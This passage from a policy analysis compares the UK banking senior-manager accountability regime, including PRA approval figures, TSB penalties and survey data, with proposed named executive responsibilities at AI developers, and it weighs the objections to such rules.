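| A regulator that licenses the bank and approves its senior managers | State and European offices that mostly receive reports and published policies | A right for the regulator to see statements and question holders |
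| Jobs with much the same content at every bank | Titles that differ between companies and change often | A description of the tasks and decisions, whatever the title |
| Decades of rules behind each duty | A few new laws and the company's own safety framework | The standard itself, such as what counts as an adequate test |

Licensing lets a bank regulator influence firms long before it penalizes anyone. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers and approved 1,146. Firms withdrew 98, and the PRA had never issued a formal rejection. Some of the withdrawals were probably refusals in practice. Neither California nor New York has a comparable power over who runs a developer's security or testing. If the FCA replaces some approvals with notifications, UK regulators will soon learn more about how much approval contributed, though the firms will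 still need a licence.

The larger problem is the lack of established rules. The responsibility "Responsible for the company's use of outside testers" resembles Abarca's duty, but no rules specify how often a developer must check those testers or what evidence it needs from them.

The findings about clarity should transfer best to AI developers. Executives who have to write down their duties and compare them will find overlaps and gaps whether or not their company is licensed. The benefit may be larger at an AI developer, where roles are less settled. The findings about diligence transfer less well, because bankers are careful partly out of fear of losing their careers. UK banks must ask for references covering the past six years before they hire a senior manager, while an AI executive who leaves one developer after a serious failure can join another without any such check.

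### Objections, replies and data

Critics of named responsibilities make three main objections. The data on each are thin, but not equally so.

| Objection | Data behind it | Reply | Data behind the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms will produce paperwork and change little | The government judged some requirements not worth their cost | Firms use the documents to run the business | 97% told the PRA that they had gone beyond mere compliance, at least to some degree |
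| One person will take the blame for a collective failure | No count of such cases | The firm stays liable, and reasonable steps are a defence | One case: TSB paid far more than Abarca |
| Good people will refuse the post | 17% of firms had found at least one role harder to fill because of the regime | Most people accept the responsibility once they understand it | 83% of firms reported no such difficulty |

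The 97% figure cited in reply to the concern about paperwork comes from firms' reports about themselves, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. Half the firms also said that the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, and some attributed this to uncertainty about how much they had to document. An AI developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model could benefit from some extra caution, but not from managers who spend their time writing memos to defend themselves. The best way to prevent this is to list in each duty the records its holder must keep.

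The sizes of the two TSB penalties do not settle the question of blame, because a bank can absorb a fine of £18.9 million more easily than a manager can recover his reputation. The PRA's survey found broad agreement that individual duties complement the board's collective responsibility, although a few firms reported tension. Neither the penalties nor the survey shows whether regulators choose the right individual. At an AI developer, the signed record in the draft clause on release should at least prevent someone from being blamed merely because they held the title.

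The most relevant evidence is on whether people are reluctant to take the post, and it is mixed. Sheedy reported early results showing that Australian executives who felt more accountable were not under excessive stress. Stress was associated with a gap between the culture a firm professed and the one it practised. But UK firms that struggled to fill posts mentioned the roles of head of operations and head of risk, which have very broad duties. Some people also told the PRA that it was hard to recruit from information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere and partly because people in those sectors were unfamiliar with the regime. AI developers hire their leaders from much the same pool, so they will probably get more refusals than banks have, especially for a post that combines several of the duties.
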